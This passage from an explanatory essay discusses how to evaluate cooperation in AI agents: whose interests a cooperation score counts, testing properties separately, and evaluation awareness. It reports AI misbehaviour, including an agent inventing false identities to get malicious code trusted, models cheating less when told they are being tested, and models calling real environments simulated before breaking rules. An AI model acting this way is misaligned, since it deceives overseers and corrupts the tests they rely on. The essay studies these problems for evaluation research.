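If only the requester's benefit counts, GPT-6 Luna was the most cooperative model in the first benchmark and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the least. If the absent team counts too, Claude looks much better. If the assessor cares about the organisation that required a review, every favour was a violation, even the harmless ones. A single cooperation score doesn't show whose gains and losses it includes, so the assessor has to state this.

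The same issue arises in Concordia's strike scenario, where workers cooperate to pressure their boss. Joining the strike counts as cooperative in the scenario, but the boss might not see it that way.

The owners probably didn't intend the damage, since they couldn't see it. But Claude's record suggests that a careful agent could avoid it, so an assessor who asks what the agent should have foreseen could still blame the others. Learning about the damage also helped. In a version where harm was possible in every task, 44% of GPT-6 Luna's favours did harm. This fell to 21% when an automatic check told agents which earlier edits had broken something, and the share of tasks with a favour rose from 78% to 87%.

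The two benchmarks also show why the mix of situations matters. Claude did favours more often than GPT-6 Luna in CooperBench and less often in the other benchmark. In a combined test, Claude would have the higher rate only if CooperBench made up more than about 56% of the tasks.

### Testing properties separately

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues against basing assessments on simulated dilemmas at all. The foundation helped sponsor the Concordia contest, but it doubts that behaviour in such simulations predicts what models do in the real world. Simple games are too unlike real situations, and models have probably seen them in training. In complicated games, it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Irrelevant changes in wording can also alter the result.

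The foundation proposes testing separate properties of agents and finding out how each one affects interactions. It groups them into five clusters:

- basic motivations, such as altruism, spite and patience
- understanding of itself and others, such as judging whom to trust
- communication and commitment, such as keeping promises at a cost
- social norms, such as following them and punishing those who break them
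- strategic ability, such as pursuing goals consistently and resisting exploitation

Capabilities differ from propensities, so an AI system may be able to deceive without tending to do so. A tester can examine one property with many different tasks, some of which may be harder to recognise as tests than a complete dilemma.

One of its warnings concerns strategic incompetence. An agent may cooperate because it hasn't noticed that defecting pays, and a tester could mistake this for goodwill. The agent might exploit others once it became more capable. In the two-dice game, a tester could check for this by asking the agent which die earns the Roller more on average. If it can't answer, its choice of the fair die is poor evidence of generosity.

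The warning fits GPT-4o, which cooperated in CoopEval partly because it chose at random. It applies less well to the strongest current agents. The foundation describes language-model agents as not very strategic, but in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities and made useful contributions to a project so that the developers would trust its malicious code. Incompetence can also make an agent look less cooperative than it is, as when models overfished a simulated lake because they miscalculated.

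The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that when properties are tested separately, predictions may fail if researchers overlook or badly define an important property. For example, an agent that keeps every promise might still do badly in a group if it trusts everyone. The foundation therefore accepts simulations as a way to check predictions. A tester could measure promise-keeping and trust separately, predict which groups of agents will sustain cooperation, and then simulate those groups to check the predictions.

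Concordia partly shows how the two methods could work together. Before the contest, its designers labelled each environment with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues later used these labels to estimate a profile of each entry's abilities and predict its scores in held-out scenarios. For most entries the predictions were better than guessing the entry's average, but for some they were worse. The profiles came from the entries' scores in the contest, so they don't replace separate tests of each ability.

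### When the agent recognises the test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. The main threat to that assumption is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent's belief that it is in a test is part of its situation, so tests it recognises, however many are run, show only how it behaves when it holds that belief.

Suppose a model betrays its partner in 1% of all tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of its tests, it betrays its partner 2% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 99% of them, it does so every time it thinks the situation is real. Tests can also overstate how often a model would betray a partner. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real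 consequences.

Recent models often suspect they are being tested. In Apollo's tests for the GPT-6 Astra system card, 41% to 51% of samples contained written reasoning about a possible test, depending on how much Astra reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't tell how far Astra's suspicions influenced its attacks. But it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before breaking rules in them, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated doesn't make its attack harmless.

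A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models it studied. Small models can recognise tests too. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that the smallest rely on a few telltale words, while those approaching 12 billion parameters increasingly reason about the context and recognise memorised benchmarks. Gemma 2 9B, which every Concordia entry used, is within the size range that paper covers.

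*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that recognising a test is separate from acting differently because of it. A tester therefore can't work out how much to adjust a score by counting the remarks in which a model suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

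Two studies from November 2026 did measure the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, and giving it a false objective moved the score in the opposite direction.

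The other study's results seem to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from one task. The two findings may also be compatible, because the added sentence hints at the objective as well as revealing the test.

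This suggests running cooperation tests with the same game under different descriptions. Some copies of the agent could be told that the test measures cooperation, some that it measures profit, and some nothing about its purpose. If the cooperation rate barely changes, guesses about the purpose probably have little effect on it. Famous games are a poor choice for the last group, because an agent that recognises a prisoner's dilemma can easily guess that the test measures cooperation.

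More realistic tests should also help. In OpenAI's simulation based on real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6% of cases. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and excluding every task in which either model expressed such a suspicion changed this only slightly, to 57% fewer. That check can't detect suspicions the models didn't express.

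Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time when it thinks the test measures cooperation and 40% of the time when it thinks the test measures profit. A tester can report both figures but can't tell from them which better predicts how the agent will treat real partners. That depends on what the agent thinks its real interactions are for, so the tester would need records of how it behaves in actual use.
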